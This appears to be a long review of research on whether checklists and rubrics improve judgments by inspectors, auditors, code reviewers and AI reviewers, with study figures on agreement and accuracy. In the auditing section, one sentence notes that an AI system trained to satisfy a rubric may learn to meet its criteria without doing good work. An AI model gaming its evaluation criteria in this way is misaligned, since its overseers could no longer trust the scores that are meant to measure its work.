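Managers can also satisfy a protocol by changing what inspectors see. If inspectors count the residents at each activity, staff can wheel in people who are asleep. In a study that Pot and colleagues review, nursing assistants in Los Angeles thought that inspectors cared mainly about visible details, such as the position of catheter bags and the completeness of charts, and that the annual visit did not fundamentally improve care.

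A 1997 law replaced Australia's 31 standards and its inspection system with accreditation, which required homes to satisfy 44 expected outcomes, many of them about management systems. In 2016, assessors found that Oakden, a state-run home in South Australia for people with dementia and severe mental illness, met all 44. The state government closed it the following year, after the state's chief psychiatrist investigated and found serious failures of care. Like Stafford Hospital, Oakden is a single case that drew attention because it failed, but it shows that a home could meet every expected outcome and still be dangerous.

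Australia's Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety estimated in its 2021 final report that at least one in three people receiving aged care had experienced substandard care. By then Australia had changed its standards again, to a set of eight. The commissioners wanted more detail about what good care involves, including how to treat wounds, manage medicines and prevent falls. The seven standards in force since November 2025 include separate standards for clinical care and for food and nutrition.

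Australia has therefore moved some way from the Braithwaites' advice, but its history does not show that they were wrong. The commissioners investigated the quality of care, which depends heavily on money and staffing, rather than whether inspectors agreed. The 1987 standards had also disappeared more than 20 years earlier. Repeating the original study under the new standards, with an independent inspector working beside each official team, would show whether the extra detail has made ratings less consistent. Such studies are rare. Of the 31 studies Pot and colleagues found on how governments regulate long-term care, only five examined reliability or validity.

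### A checklist format with no visible effect

Differences between countries have too many possible explanations, so experiments within one inspectorate are more informative. The health department of Seattle and King County, Washington, accidentally created one in 2005 when it revised its restaurant rules. Inspectors received a checklist for critical violations, the more dangerous kind, but still had to remember the others. Some violations of each kind stayed the same in the new code.

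In a Cato Institute brief, Ho, Sam Sherman and Phil Wyman (2018) used 95,087 inspections to compare how often the same 37 inspectors cited 15 of these unchanged items in the same restaurants before and after the revision. If the checklist helped, citations of the items on it should have risen relative to citations of the items left to memory. The researchers found no appreciable difference, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a moderate effect. Giving an item more prominence, however, markedly changed how often inspectors cited it.

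This evidence isolates the effect of the checklist format unusually well, because the department gave no new training on the unchanged items. Surgical and catheter programs introduced a list along with training, equipment and supervision. But these inspectors did the same job every day and probably remembered the common violations without help, so the result is less relevant to a surgical team in an emergency. It also covers only the violations inspectors wrote down, because nobody independently recorded which ones were present.

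### Inspectors who watched each other work

In 2014 the same department tried to make its inspectors more consistent by having them work in pairs. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) describes the experiment, which Ho led with Becky Elias, who managed the county's food program. They randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review, while the rest worked as usual. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer review group spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored each restaurant separately and then compared their results.

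The two inspectors cited major items differently in 60% of these visits, although they were looking at the same kitchen. In one restaurant, they disagreed about whether Caesar dressing made with raw eggs was a violation. They differed in how serious they thought a risk was and in how they read the code. The federal model for such codes runs to nearly 800 pages.

Inspectors disagree about any particular item less often than the 60% figure suggests, because a visit counts as a disagreement if they differ on even one item. If a visit covered 25 major items and disagreements were independent, a disagreement rate of less than 4% per item would produce the 60% figure. Restaurant owners would still have reason to worry, since a single major violation can change a rating.

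The researchers then looked at more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had done alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect 17% to 19% more violations. Ho reports that the increase came mainly from inspectors who had rarely cited anything before, so the group became more consistent as well as stricter. Inspectors also picked up useful habits from one another. One veteran routinely asked delicatessen managers to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer that looks clean can be contaminated inside.

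Because the county assigned inspectors at random, this experiment is much stronger evidence than the comparison of nursing homes. It supports the Braithwaites' view that inspectors become more consistent by discussing real cases, but it does not show that vague standards work better than detailed rules. The department also used the disagreements to find the items that caused most confusion, wrote clearer guidance on them and trained the peer-review group to apply it, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the guidance from that of the paired visits. More citations do not necessarily mean more accurate citations, although the strict inspectors were probably finding real violations that the lenient ones had let pass.

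*Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments* (Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2014), a smaller Dutch study, tested discussion and changes to the form separately. Nursing-home inspectors rated each topic from "no risk" to "very high risk" and could tick specific warning signs to support the rating. The study randomly assigned some inspectors a revised form that worded the signs positively and required inspectors to tick them. Their ratings were no more reliable than those made with the old form, and no closer to the correct ratings, which three former inspectors had set.

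Fifteen inspectors later attended a meeting where they had 30 minutes for each of two topics to agree on how to rank written cases by risk. When they rated new cases with the old form, reliability rose to 0.59 and the correlation with the correct ratings to 0.48, the best results in the study. Both figures are modest, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that were hard to tell apart. Ten colleagues did not attend the meeting, so the inspectors who did may also have been the most motivated. Tuijn and colleagues calculated that sending more inspectors on each visit would help too, as averaging independent judgments should.

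King County later introduced public ratings for restaurants, and inspectors then cited fewer critical violations. But the county had also hired independent inspectors to observe food handling without reporting to the owners, and they found no appreciable improvement. Ho and Elias concluded that the ratings had made the regular inspectors more reluctant to record violations. After 18 months, the ratings had no detectable effect on foodborne illness.

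## Do checklists help auditors and code reviewers find hidden problems?

Accounting fraud and missing steps in a computer program are difficult cases for a checklist, because its items describe faults that someone has already thought of. An executive who invents sales also prepares false invoices, because he expects auditors to look for invoices. A step that a programmer forgot to write can be just as hard to find, even though no one concealed the fault. By contrast, a food inspector can usually see a dirty meat slicer once someone has taken it apart.

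### Red-flag questionnaires

Auditors call the warning signs of fraud "red flags". Typical examples are a domineering chief executive and managers whose bonuses depend on the share price. A red-flag questionnaire lists such signs, and the auditor goes through them before judging how likely fraud is.

In 1989, the accounting researcher Karen Pincus gave auditors a case about either a fraudulent company or an honest one, and had some of them complete a questionnaire. Those who used it considered a wider and more uniform range of warning signs. But they were less likely to recognize the fraud, according to the review of research in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013). The questionnaire made no difference when the company was honest.

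Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real fraud case from US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) files. Some received a standard risk checklist and others had none. Some also received a standard audit program, a ready-made set of tests, while the rest designed their tests from scratch.

Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard program planned less effective tests than those without it, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Auditors who thought the risk was high did want to consult a specialist, but they did not plan better tests. So even a checklist that made auditors more suspicious might help mainly by leading them to consult a specialist.

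Asare and Wright used only a fraudulent company, so their experiment cannot show whether the checklist made auditors worse at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones or just less suspicious of all companies. Less suspicion would at least spare honest companies some needless investigation, but Pincus's result with the honest company suggests that checklists do not provide even that benefit.

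### A form that made auditors more lenient

Auditors use a disclosure checklist to check whether a company's accounts contain all the information that accounting rules require. An auditor might confirm, for example, that the company has explained how it valued a patent, but the checklist does not cover whether the value is reasonable.

Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker tested whether completing such a list affects that second question. They gave 55 auditors from two Dutch offices of a Big Four accounting firm two cases about a fictitious company. In one, the company wrote down the value of a patent to lower its current profit, which would leave it a reserve for a worse year. In the other, it raised its current profit by how it recorded revenue from a construction contract. Both methods were aggressive, but neither clearly broke a rule.

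About half of the auditors first completed a disclosure checklist, with 14 items for the patent and 11 for the contract. The accounts contained all the relevant items. On an eleven-point scale of acceptability, auditors without the checklist gave both methods an average of 4.2, while those with it gave the patent method an average of 6.2 and the contract method 5.8.

The researchers also told some auditors that the company's managers had hired them, and others that an independent audit committee had. The auditors hired by managers were the strictest group without a checklist but the most lenient with one. The published version of the study, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2017), emphasizes this result, arguing that the checklist makes auditors favor the client particularly when management appoints them.

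The cases had no correct answer, so the lenient auditors were not necessarily wrong. But filling in a form that doesn't cover an accounting method shouldn't make an auditor more willing to accept it. Auditors in every group believed they had looked at the accounts critically, so those affected probably did not notice the form's influence.

### How a list narrows a search

One explanation is that people stop looking for things the list omits. Van Rinsum and colleagues compare this to automation bias, which psychologists have found among users of computerized aids. When the aid gives no warning, users tend to overlook problems they could have seen themselves. An auditor working through 40 red flags might not notice that a warehouse is too small for the stock it supposedly holds.

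Another explanation is dilution, in which irrelevant facts weaken the effect of a relevant one. Hackenbrack found in 1992 that auditors' estimates of fraud risk became less extreme when he mixed uninformative evidence with informative evidence. A long questionnaire can easily produce such a mixture. Suppose 2% of companies commit a certain fraud, and one warning sign is 20 times as common among them as among honest companies. An auditor who sees that sign should raise her estimate from 2% to about 29%. If she then answers 19 more questions whose answers are equally common in both kinds of company, her estimate should stay at 29%. But she may well lower it, because one bad answer out of 20 looks like a good result.

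But harmless answers are sometimes evidence against fraud. If each of the 19 is only 90% as common among fraudulent companies as among honest ones, and the answers are independent, they lower the probability of fraud to about 5%. The auditor would then be right to relax even if this company turned out to be a fraud, so a low risk rating in a single fraud case doesn't prove bad reasoning.

Finishing a list can also make a checker feel free to stop looking. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding studied how auditors decide they have seen enough. They gave 20 experienced auditors in Sydney a folder of 89 documents about a wine company, whose identity was disguised, and asked them to think aloud while looking for the company's most significant risks. The auditors could stop whenever they liked. They sometimes built up a picture of the business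 and looked for anything that did not fit, and sometimes worked through a mental list of things to find.

Auditors who relied more on a mental list read fewer documents (a correlation of −0.50). Those who relied more on a mental picture of the business found more of the seven risks (0.45), but this result is fragile. When White and Harding divided the auditors into two groups, the group that relied more on a mental picture found slightly fewer risks (2.8 against 3.4). Some auditors also had a printed 20-item checklist, which most of them ignored and a few used as a final review. The study is therefore weak evidence that auditors who search by list stop early, and it provides little evidence about firms that require auditors to complete a printed checklist.

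In the Dutch experiment, the number of items that auditors marked as missing on the form had no relation to their ratings. If reassuring answers had made the auditors lenient, those who marked more items as missing should have given stricter ratings. This suggests that going through the form made them less critical whatever answers they gave, but the evidence is weak because fewer than 30 auditors used it.

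Fraud adds a problem that none of these experiments tested, because their participants read a written case and faced no opponent. A dishonest manager can read the auditing standards, remember what last year's auditors asked for, and prepare an innocent answer to each question, which is easier when the checklist is predictable. Similarly, an AI system trained to satisfy a rubric may learn to meet its criteria without doing good work.

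Auditors can respond by thinking about what the manager is trying to achieve. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a 2008 thesis, auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when a prompt made them link the red flags to the managers' goals. For instance, a manager who needs to report a certain profit to keep a bank loan has a reason to bring forward sales in the last week of the year. The prompt is also a fixed procedure, but it requires auditors to explain the red flags instead of counting them.

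### Were the checklists just badly designed?

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, think researchers have been too quick to blame checklists. They argue that much of the criticism concerns generic lists used by individual auditors who combine the answers by judgment. An auditor using a generic list might ask a software company about unsold stock, and has no guidance on whether one alarming answer outweighs 19 harmless ones. Boritz and Timoshenko recommend adapting fraud checklists to the client and the task, and using a formal model to combine the answers. They say a checklist's value depends on the kind of audit task, the list's design, how auditors apply it and the setting they work in.

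Their second recommendation applies Meehl's argument to fraud. Pincus's auditors who used the questionnaire collected more warning signs but reached worse conclusions, as one would expect if people are bad at combining information. A formula would remove dilution because it can give irrelevant answers a weight of zero.

Research on other aids gives checklists some support. Van Rinsum and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Eining, Jones and Loebbecke in which a checklist did not help auditors judge the probability of fraud, but a more advanced expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning) helped them tell fraudulent cases from honest ones. They also cite a 2006 experiment in which auditors with a questionnaire found more weaknesses in a company's internal controls, such as rules about who may approve a payment. A list should catch a missing control because the fault is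 specific and foreseeable.

The red flags may also be poor signs of fraud. North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* describes research by Joseph Brazel, Keith Jones and Qiyang Lian, who surveyed 30 auditors about the benchmarks they use to spot suspicious figures. The researchers tested the benchmarks on 429 frauds that the SEC had confirmed between 1994 and 2014, and on companies with no known fraud. The two most popular benchmarks compared a company's figures with its own previous year or with other figures in its accounts. Neither was a good indicator of fraud, and in some periods they did not work at all.

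The best indicator, which auditors used less often, was the gap between a company's revenue growth and its industry's. A manager who falsifies one figure in the accounts can adjust the others to match, but he can't change his competitors' sales. He could still keep the fraud small enough to avoid an obvious gap. The data also include only detected frauds, and the best-hidden ones may look different. Even so, an auditor who follows a list of popular benchmarks will probably miss frauds that a better list would reveal, as Boritz and Timoshenko would predict.

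Their argument is weaker against the Dutch experiment. The disclosure checklists were based on one that auditors use, suited the two cases, and did what they were meant to do. They harmed a different judgment, so more customization would not have prevented the harm. A firm might do better to have auditors rate the accounting method before they open the checklist.

Researchers could settle the dispute by giving auditors a mixture of fraudulent and honest companies. One group would work without a checklist. The others would use either a generic list or one customized for the client, and would combine the answers themselves or with a formula. Some frauds should leave signs that neither list mentions. If Boritz and Timoshenko are right, auditors with a customized list and a formula should distinguish fraud from honesty better than those with no list. If the critics are right, any list should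 make auditors worse at finding the frauds it does not cover.

Existing studies test only parts of this design. The expert system in the 1997 study changed more than how auditors combined the answers, and it came well before Boritz and Timoshenko's argument. A more recent experiment compared a general list with a customized one, but its participants were reviewing software.

### Giving readers a task instead of a question

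In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of checking a requirements document, which describes what software must do and is often written before the code. Forty-eight graduate students, in teams of three, looked for faults in specifications for a car's cruise control and a system that monitors water levels. Some received only a description of the types of fault. Others also received a checklist, with questions taken from several companies' lists.

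The third group used scenarios, each a procedure for finding one class of fault. In each team, one reader looked for inconsistent data, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

In a later study, also titled *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams found these shares of the known faults on average:

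| Readers and document | Unguided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

In every row, scenarios did best and the checklist did worst, although the difference between the checklist and unguided reading was not statistically significant among students. Each figure for the professionals is the average of only two teams.

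Porter and colleagues found that students who used a scenario were no worse than the others at finding faults outside it, even though the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. A narrow task therefore does not always keep readers from finding other problems, perhaps because they notice these while trying to understand the document.

A reader can easily answer a checklist question such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" by skimming the page and saying yes. A scenario requires the reader to produce something, such as the name of a function that uses each piece of data. Suppose a document says that a library's software must email members whose books are overdue. Most readers would say this function is clear if asked. But a reader who has to list every piece of data the function needs, and find where the software gets it, will discover that the document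 doesn't require the software to collect email addresses. Pilots benefit in a similar way when they must read out an altimeter setting instead of saying "checked".

Part of the scenarios' advantage, however, may have come from dividing the work among readers. If three readers each find 20% of the faults, the team finds 60% if there is no overlap but only 20% if they all find the same ones. The checklist readers all had the same list, so their work probably overlapped more. Giving each of them a different third of the checklist would have made a fairer comparison.

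The result has not always held up. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used the original researchers' materials and found no advantage for scenarios. It reports difficulties in adapting the materials to participants with different skills and a different culture, which could explain the failure. Even so, a method that depends this much on its users would be a risky choice for a company. The study confirmed that team meetings after individual reading did not increase the number of faults found. In Porter and Votta's experiments, teams forgot or dropped at least as many faults at the meeting as they discovered there. Discussion did make King County's restaurant inspectors stricter and more consistent, but they applied what they learned to later visits.

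Comparisons of checklists with unguided reading have also produced mixed results. In one experiment, students with a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms. Another, *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), found no significant difference between the methods.

### Checklists in modern code review

Most programmers now review code less formally. A colleague reads each proposed change, comments on it, and approves it or asks for corrections. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, asked 70 developers to review three changes without guidance, with a checklist, or with a guided checklist that led them through the code step by step.

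The guided checklist was associated with better results on the small change, and the ordinary checklist with better results on one of the two large ones. Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves told the magazine Horizons that in a complex task the guided version "limits the individual approach". That is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it because most participants had little experience of code review and found few defects whichever method they used.

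A fixed order may hinder experienced reviewers more than less experienced ones. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves (2025) observed ten experienced reviewers during 25 reviews of real changes. They typically started by learning the background to a change, then moved between reading code, testing it and discussing it as opportunities arose. A checklist that makes them go through the files in sequence could interrupt this process, although the study did not test one.

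In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested a customized checklist for security reviews. They asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of code with two planted flaws. One flaw wrote users' passwords into an error log, and the other protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. Some reviewers received no special instructions, while the rest were told to look for security problems. One of the instructed groups also had a general checklist with 22 items, and another had a checklist with seven items chosen to suit this code. Both checklists covered both flaws.

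| Instructions | Found the password log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with the general checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the customized checklist | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues say that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The probability of finding a flaw rose by less, though still by a lot, from 12% to 54% across the two flaws and all the instructed groups. Neither checklist added a significant benefit.

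This result does not fit well with Boritz and Timoshenko's argument, which implies that customizing the list should have helped. But the groups were small, and for MD5 the data are consistent with effects ranging from an increase in detection of almost 30 percentage points to a decrease of more than 10. Reviewers also had no warning signs to combine, so the experiment did not test a formula for combining them.

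The reviewers' explanations suggest that the short instruction helped so much because it directed their attention to security problems. Several of those who had not been told about security said they had been thinking about other things, such as the structure of the code. The instruction did not confine reviewers to particular items, but it also could not supply missing knowledge, which was the main reason that instructed reviewers without a checklist gave for overlooking MD5. Even with the customized checklist, which covered the flaw, 13 of 41 reviewers missed it.

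## Do rubrics make AI reviewers more reliable?

Schools, software companies and AI laboratories now use language models to review essays, legal memos, code and the output of other models. Developers often give these AI reviewers a rubric, hoping it will help them judge more consistently and more like experts.

### From criteria to a score

Rubric scoring takes three steps. Someone writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. The AI reviewer then reads the work and marks each criterion 1 if the work meets it and 0 if it does not. Finally, a program combines the marks:

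score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and finance professionals to write rubrics for 1,100 questions of the kind their clients ask. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, with weights of up to 10 for merits and down to −10 for faults.

Negative weights require a small change to the formula. Suppose a tenant asks how to get her deposit back. The rubric gives 10 points for stating the landlord's legal deadline, 6 for telling her to write to him, 4 for suggesting that she photograph the apartment, and −8 for advising her to stop paying rent. An answer that states the deadline, suggests photographs and advises her to stop paying rent earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points. Dividing by the sum of all four weights, 12, would give a flawless answer 20/12, or 167%. Akyürek and colleagues therefore divide by the sum of the positive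 weights alone, so this answer scores 6/20, or 30%, and a flawless one scores 100%.

Some rubrics allow partial credit. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool that scores each criterion on several levels. In its example, four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and a text reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5. The text's score is (75 + 40 + 90 + 75) / 5, or 56 out of 100. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares yes-or-no marks with a three-level scale. A middle level is fairer to an answer that half meets a criterion, but it gives reviewers two boundaries to disagree about instead of one.

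An AI reviewer can also judge without marking criteria separately, either by giving a piece one overall score, like the global ratings in medical examinations, or by choosing the better of two pieces. Choosing is often easier than deciding what deserves a 7 out of 10, but it does not show whether either piece is good enough.

Whether rubrics make AI reviewers more reliable depends on the kind of agreement being measured. Reviewers may agree with one another, agree with experts on whether a piece meets each criterion, or give total scores that match experts' opinion of how good the piece is. The last comes closest to validity. A rubric can improve one kind of agreement without improving the others.

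### Marking one criterion at a time

The most favorable evidence concerns single criteria. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three AI models mark answers to 101 of their questions. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.54. By this measure, replacing one expert with either OpenAI model would hardly reduce consistency.

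But a kappa of 0.59 also means that qualified people often disagreed when applying criteria that the project had tried to make objective. Other experts had accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate and relevant, so people can evidently approve a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on much longer work, either research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or records of AI coding sessions averaging 49,400. Two groups of people labeled all 2,458 cases independently, then settled their disagreements. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages a reviewer's success rates on criteria the work met and on criteria it did not, so guessing scores 50%.

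On the research reports, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% and the human labelers averaged 94.5%. On the coding sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the humans 90.5%. The comparison probably overstates the humans' accuracy, because their own labels were the starting point for the answer key. Peng and colleagues had also removed the criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, about 6% of the total, so a company that uses its rubrics as written should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

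Even an AI reviewer that is 90% accurate on each criterion will often fail to pick the better of two close answers. Suppose one answer meets 12 of 16 equally weighted criteria and another meets 10. If the reviewer gets each mark wrong 10% of the time, at random, it will rank the better answer first in about 75% of cases, tie the two in 15% and rank the worse one first in 10%.

AI reviewers are also much less accurate on hard cases than their average scores suggest. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 checks on which four AI models had disagreed when they first marked the whole rubric. A case was classed as easy if the four agreed after looking at the criterion on its own, and hard if they still disagreed and two further models settled it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that many researchers have used as a reviewer, scored 84% on the easy cases and 56% on the hard ones.

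OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the hard cases, at 85%, but it was one of the two models that had set the answers. Gemini 3 Pro, which had no part in setting them, scored 83%. People who checked 160 of the labels in the answer key agreed with only 85% of them. The hard cases therefore show that AI reviewers differ a lot, but they are less reliable for estimating how often each one is wrong.

How much a rubric improves an AI reviewer's reliability depends largely on whether its criteria describe something a reader can see in the text. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares how five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture on several rubrics. For task quality, the models' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with one another. For two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high.

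*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that AI reviewers come closest to human raters where a rubric describes something visible, and fall short where a level's meaning depends on the raters' habits. For example, people who grade essays by learners of English may compare them with other learners' essays, even though the rubric does not tell them to. An AI reviewer that applies the rubric literally will then give lower scores. The data could not rule out another explanation, that the AI reviewers had a general tendency to avoid top marks.

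### Rewording a rubric until AI reviewers agree

When AI reviewers disagree about a criterion, its author may want to reword it until they agree, much as regulators write more specific rules when inspectors disagree. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this with five models: three versions of Anthropic's Claude and small models from OpenAI and Google.

Han and Kim first split each rubric into separate criteria and had the five models mark a sample of work. One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the criteria that had caused the most disagreement, using the disputed cases and the reviewers' explanations. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. Human ratings played no part in choosing or editing the criteria. Han and Kim used them only at the end, to check whether the edited rubrics had moved the AI reviewers' marks closer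 to those ratings.

The results for news summaries were:

| Rubric | Agreement among AI reviewers | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

The first column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but works with more than two reviewers. The second gives Kendall's tau, which compares how two rankings order each pair of items and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

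Rewriting the disputed criteria clearly made the AI reviewers agree more with each other, but it did not detectably increase their agreement with the experts. Rewriting other criteria seemed to increase agreement with experts slightly more, though that difference could be due to chance. On two other sets of material, medical conversations and casual chat, the procedure produced no clear gain in either kind of agreement. The medical test was weak because the edits affected only 15% of the cases.

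This is probably because disagreement shows that a criterion is unclear, but not what the experts meant by it. Suppose a rubric requires a summary to be "economical". Some reviewers may take this to mean short, and others free of repetition. If the experts meant free of repetition but the editor settles on short, the AI reviewers will agree with each other and all be wrong. Han and Kim sensibly suggest using AI disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide how to clarify them.

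Agreement among AI reviewers is still informative about individual cases. In a human-labeled sample, Pan and colleagues found that four models were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but the majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. Unanimity is a good sign that a case is easy, but rewriting a criterion to produce it can make reviewers agree on a hard case without making them right.

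Reviewers can also come to agree by looking more carefully. Pan and colleagues had three models score the same set of AI responses. When the models marked the whole rubric at once and gave no reasons, their scores for the set ranged from 55% to 80%. When they took one criterion at a time and explained each mark, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. In a separate test, these two changes also improved accuracy, so the evidence that this procedure makes reviewers more reliable seems stronger than the evidence for rewording.

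### Does the total match experts' opinion?

A reviewer could mark every criterion correctly and still rank the work badly if the criteria or their weights are wrong. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026) tests for this with 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or explaining a merger agreement to a client. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels of quality by telling it how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance to show. Practicing attorneys then either scored all three levels with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

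The attorneys' comparisons recovered the intended order of the three pieces almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation for their rubric scores was only 0.15, barely better than for a random order. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one piece with the rubric took 4.7 minutes.

When GPT-5.4 did the same tasks, its comparisons again recovered the intended order better than its rubric scores did. Its rankings matched the attorneys' more closely when the model and the attorneys both used comparisons (0.38) than when both used the rubric (0.20). For a smaller version of the model, the figures were 0.61 and 0.24.

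This test favors comparisons. An instruction to show less nuance may produce a duller memo that still contains every point a client needs, and giving it full marks under a rubric would not be a mistake. The attorneys may also have preferred longer or more polished work. But the result still counts against these rubrics, even if the intended order is a poor standard. The attorneys' comparisons followed that order closely and the rubric totals hardly followed it, so the totals cannot have matched the attorneys' preferences well.

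Comparing pieces in pairs becomes slow when there are many of them. Comparing every pair among 20 memos would take 190 comparisons, or about six hours at the attorneys' median speed, whereas scoring all 20 with a rubric would take just over an hour and a half. Comparing only some of the pairs saves time but still produces a ranking without reasons. The researchers recommend comparisons as the default for ranking legal work, and rubrics where someone needs to know what is wrong with a piece. Medical examiners have a similar reason to keep their checklists.

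*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) also found that AI reviewers handle concrete questions better than overall preferences. Three experts judged each of 100 samples, and the researchers compared the experts' majority choice with the choices of AI models. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts about which output was better 50% of the time, no better than chance. A majority vote of three models reached 69% agreement, with a kappa of 0.30. The models agreed with the experts 78% to 84% of the time about which output addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time about which was more clearly executed.

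Bai and colleagues report better results for rubrics in ordinary writing. In an experiment with 48 people, those who revised a text with the researchers' interactive rubric improved its score more than those who had a plain rubric or general AI comments. An AI reviewer scored the texts, and the researchers found that its scores closely matched a set of expert ratings and the judgments of two further experts. But two experts are very few, and people who revise a text with help from an AI reviewer may learn to please AI reviewers in particular.

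### Complicated rubrics and helpful examples

A rubric may also be too complicated for an AI reviewer to apply well. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 score student essays from three assignments. One assignment's rubric combined many interlocking considerations into a single overall score, and GPT-4o's ranking of those essays had a Kendall's tau of only 0.44 with the human ranking. For the other two assignments, which had simpler rubrics, tau was 0.70 and 0.63. Llama showed a similar but smaller gap.

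Huynh and colleagues conclude that complex rubrics tend to lower the models' agreement with people. This is plausible, but the essays differed along with the rubrics, and nobody scored the same essays with both a simple and a complicated version of one overall rubric. The Braithwaites' evidence for their reliability paradox has the same weakness. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow complicated instructions better.

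Splitting an overall score into separate criteria did not reliably help. Huynh and colleagues also tested how well the models judged whether AI answers had followed instructions. GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.54 with people's overall scores. When GPT-4o and the people instead answered a yes-or-no question about each part of the instructions, the tau between their totals was 0.46. This may be partly because the totals counted every question equally, so a missing title lowered the total as much as a missing answer.

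Examples were more useful, at least for some models. Adding three scored essays and some background to the rubric brought GPT-4o's scores closer to human scores on every essay criterion. For word choice on one assignment, the additions raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51. According to Han and Kim, Sharma and colleagues also found that concrete examples improved agreement with people, while agreement fell when a language model elaborated the criteria. A company that has a model expand its rubric should therefore check the longer version against human scores before using it.

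### Listing what should be there

An AI reviewer can draw its checklist from the piece it is reviewing or from a good answer, and the choice matters a great deal when the fault is an omission. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared several methods of checking an answer against a reference text. In one, the model listed every claim in the answer and checked each against the reference. In another, it listed every claim in the reference and checked whether the answer covered each one. In a third, it judged the answer as a whole, using a short rubric that mentioned correctness and completeness.

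One test used ambiguous questions that have several correct answers. Half of the answers were copies of the reference, and the other half contained only part of the required information. The models classified these shares correctly:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the claims in the answer | 78% | 57% | 55% |
| Judge the answer as a whole | 85% | 72% | 70% |
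| List the claims in the reference | 98% | 93% | 87% |

When they listed the answer's own claims, two of the three models scored little better than the 50% they would have scored by calling every answer complete. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers with this method, but 87% when it listed the claims in the reference instead. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so a reviewer who checks only those claims has no reminder of what is missing.

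The instructions for listing the answer's claims did not mention completeness, but this omission does not seem to explain the poor results. Zhang also tested instructions that mentioned it, on a smaller sample, and judging the answer as a whole still worked better.

The ranking of the methods changed when the fault was a false statement. On questions that invite common misconceptions, listing the answer's claims worked at least as well as an overall judgment for every model tested, and significantly better for two. It also did better on 60 answers that Zhang labeled by hand using a looser standard of completeness. So no method is best for every purpose, and a company has to decide whether omissions or false statements matter more to it.

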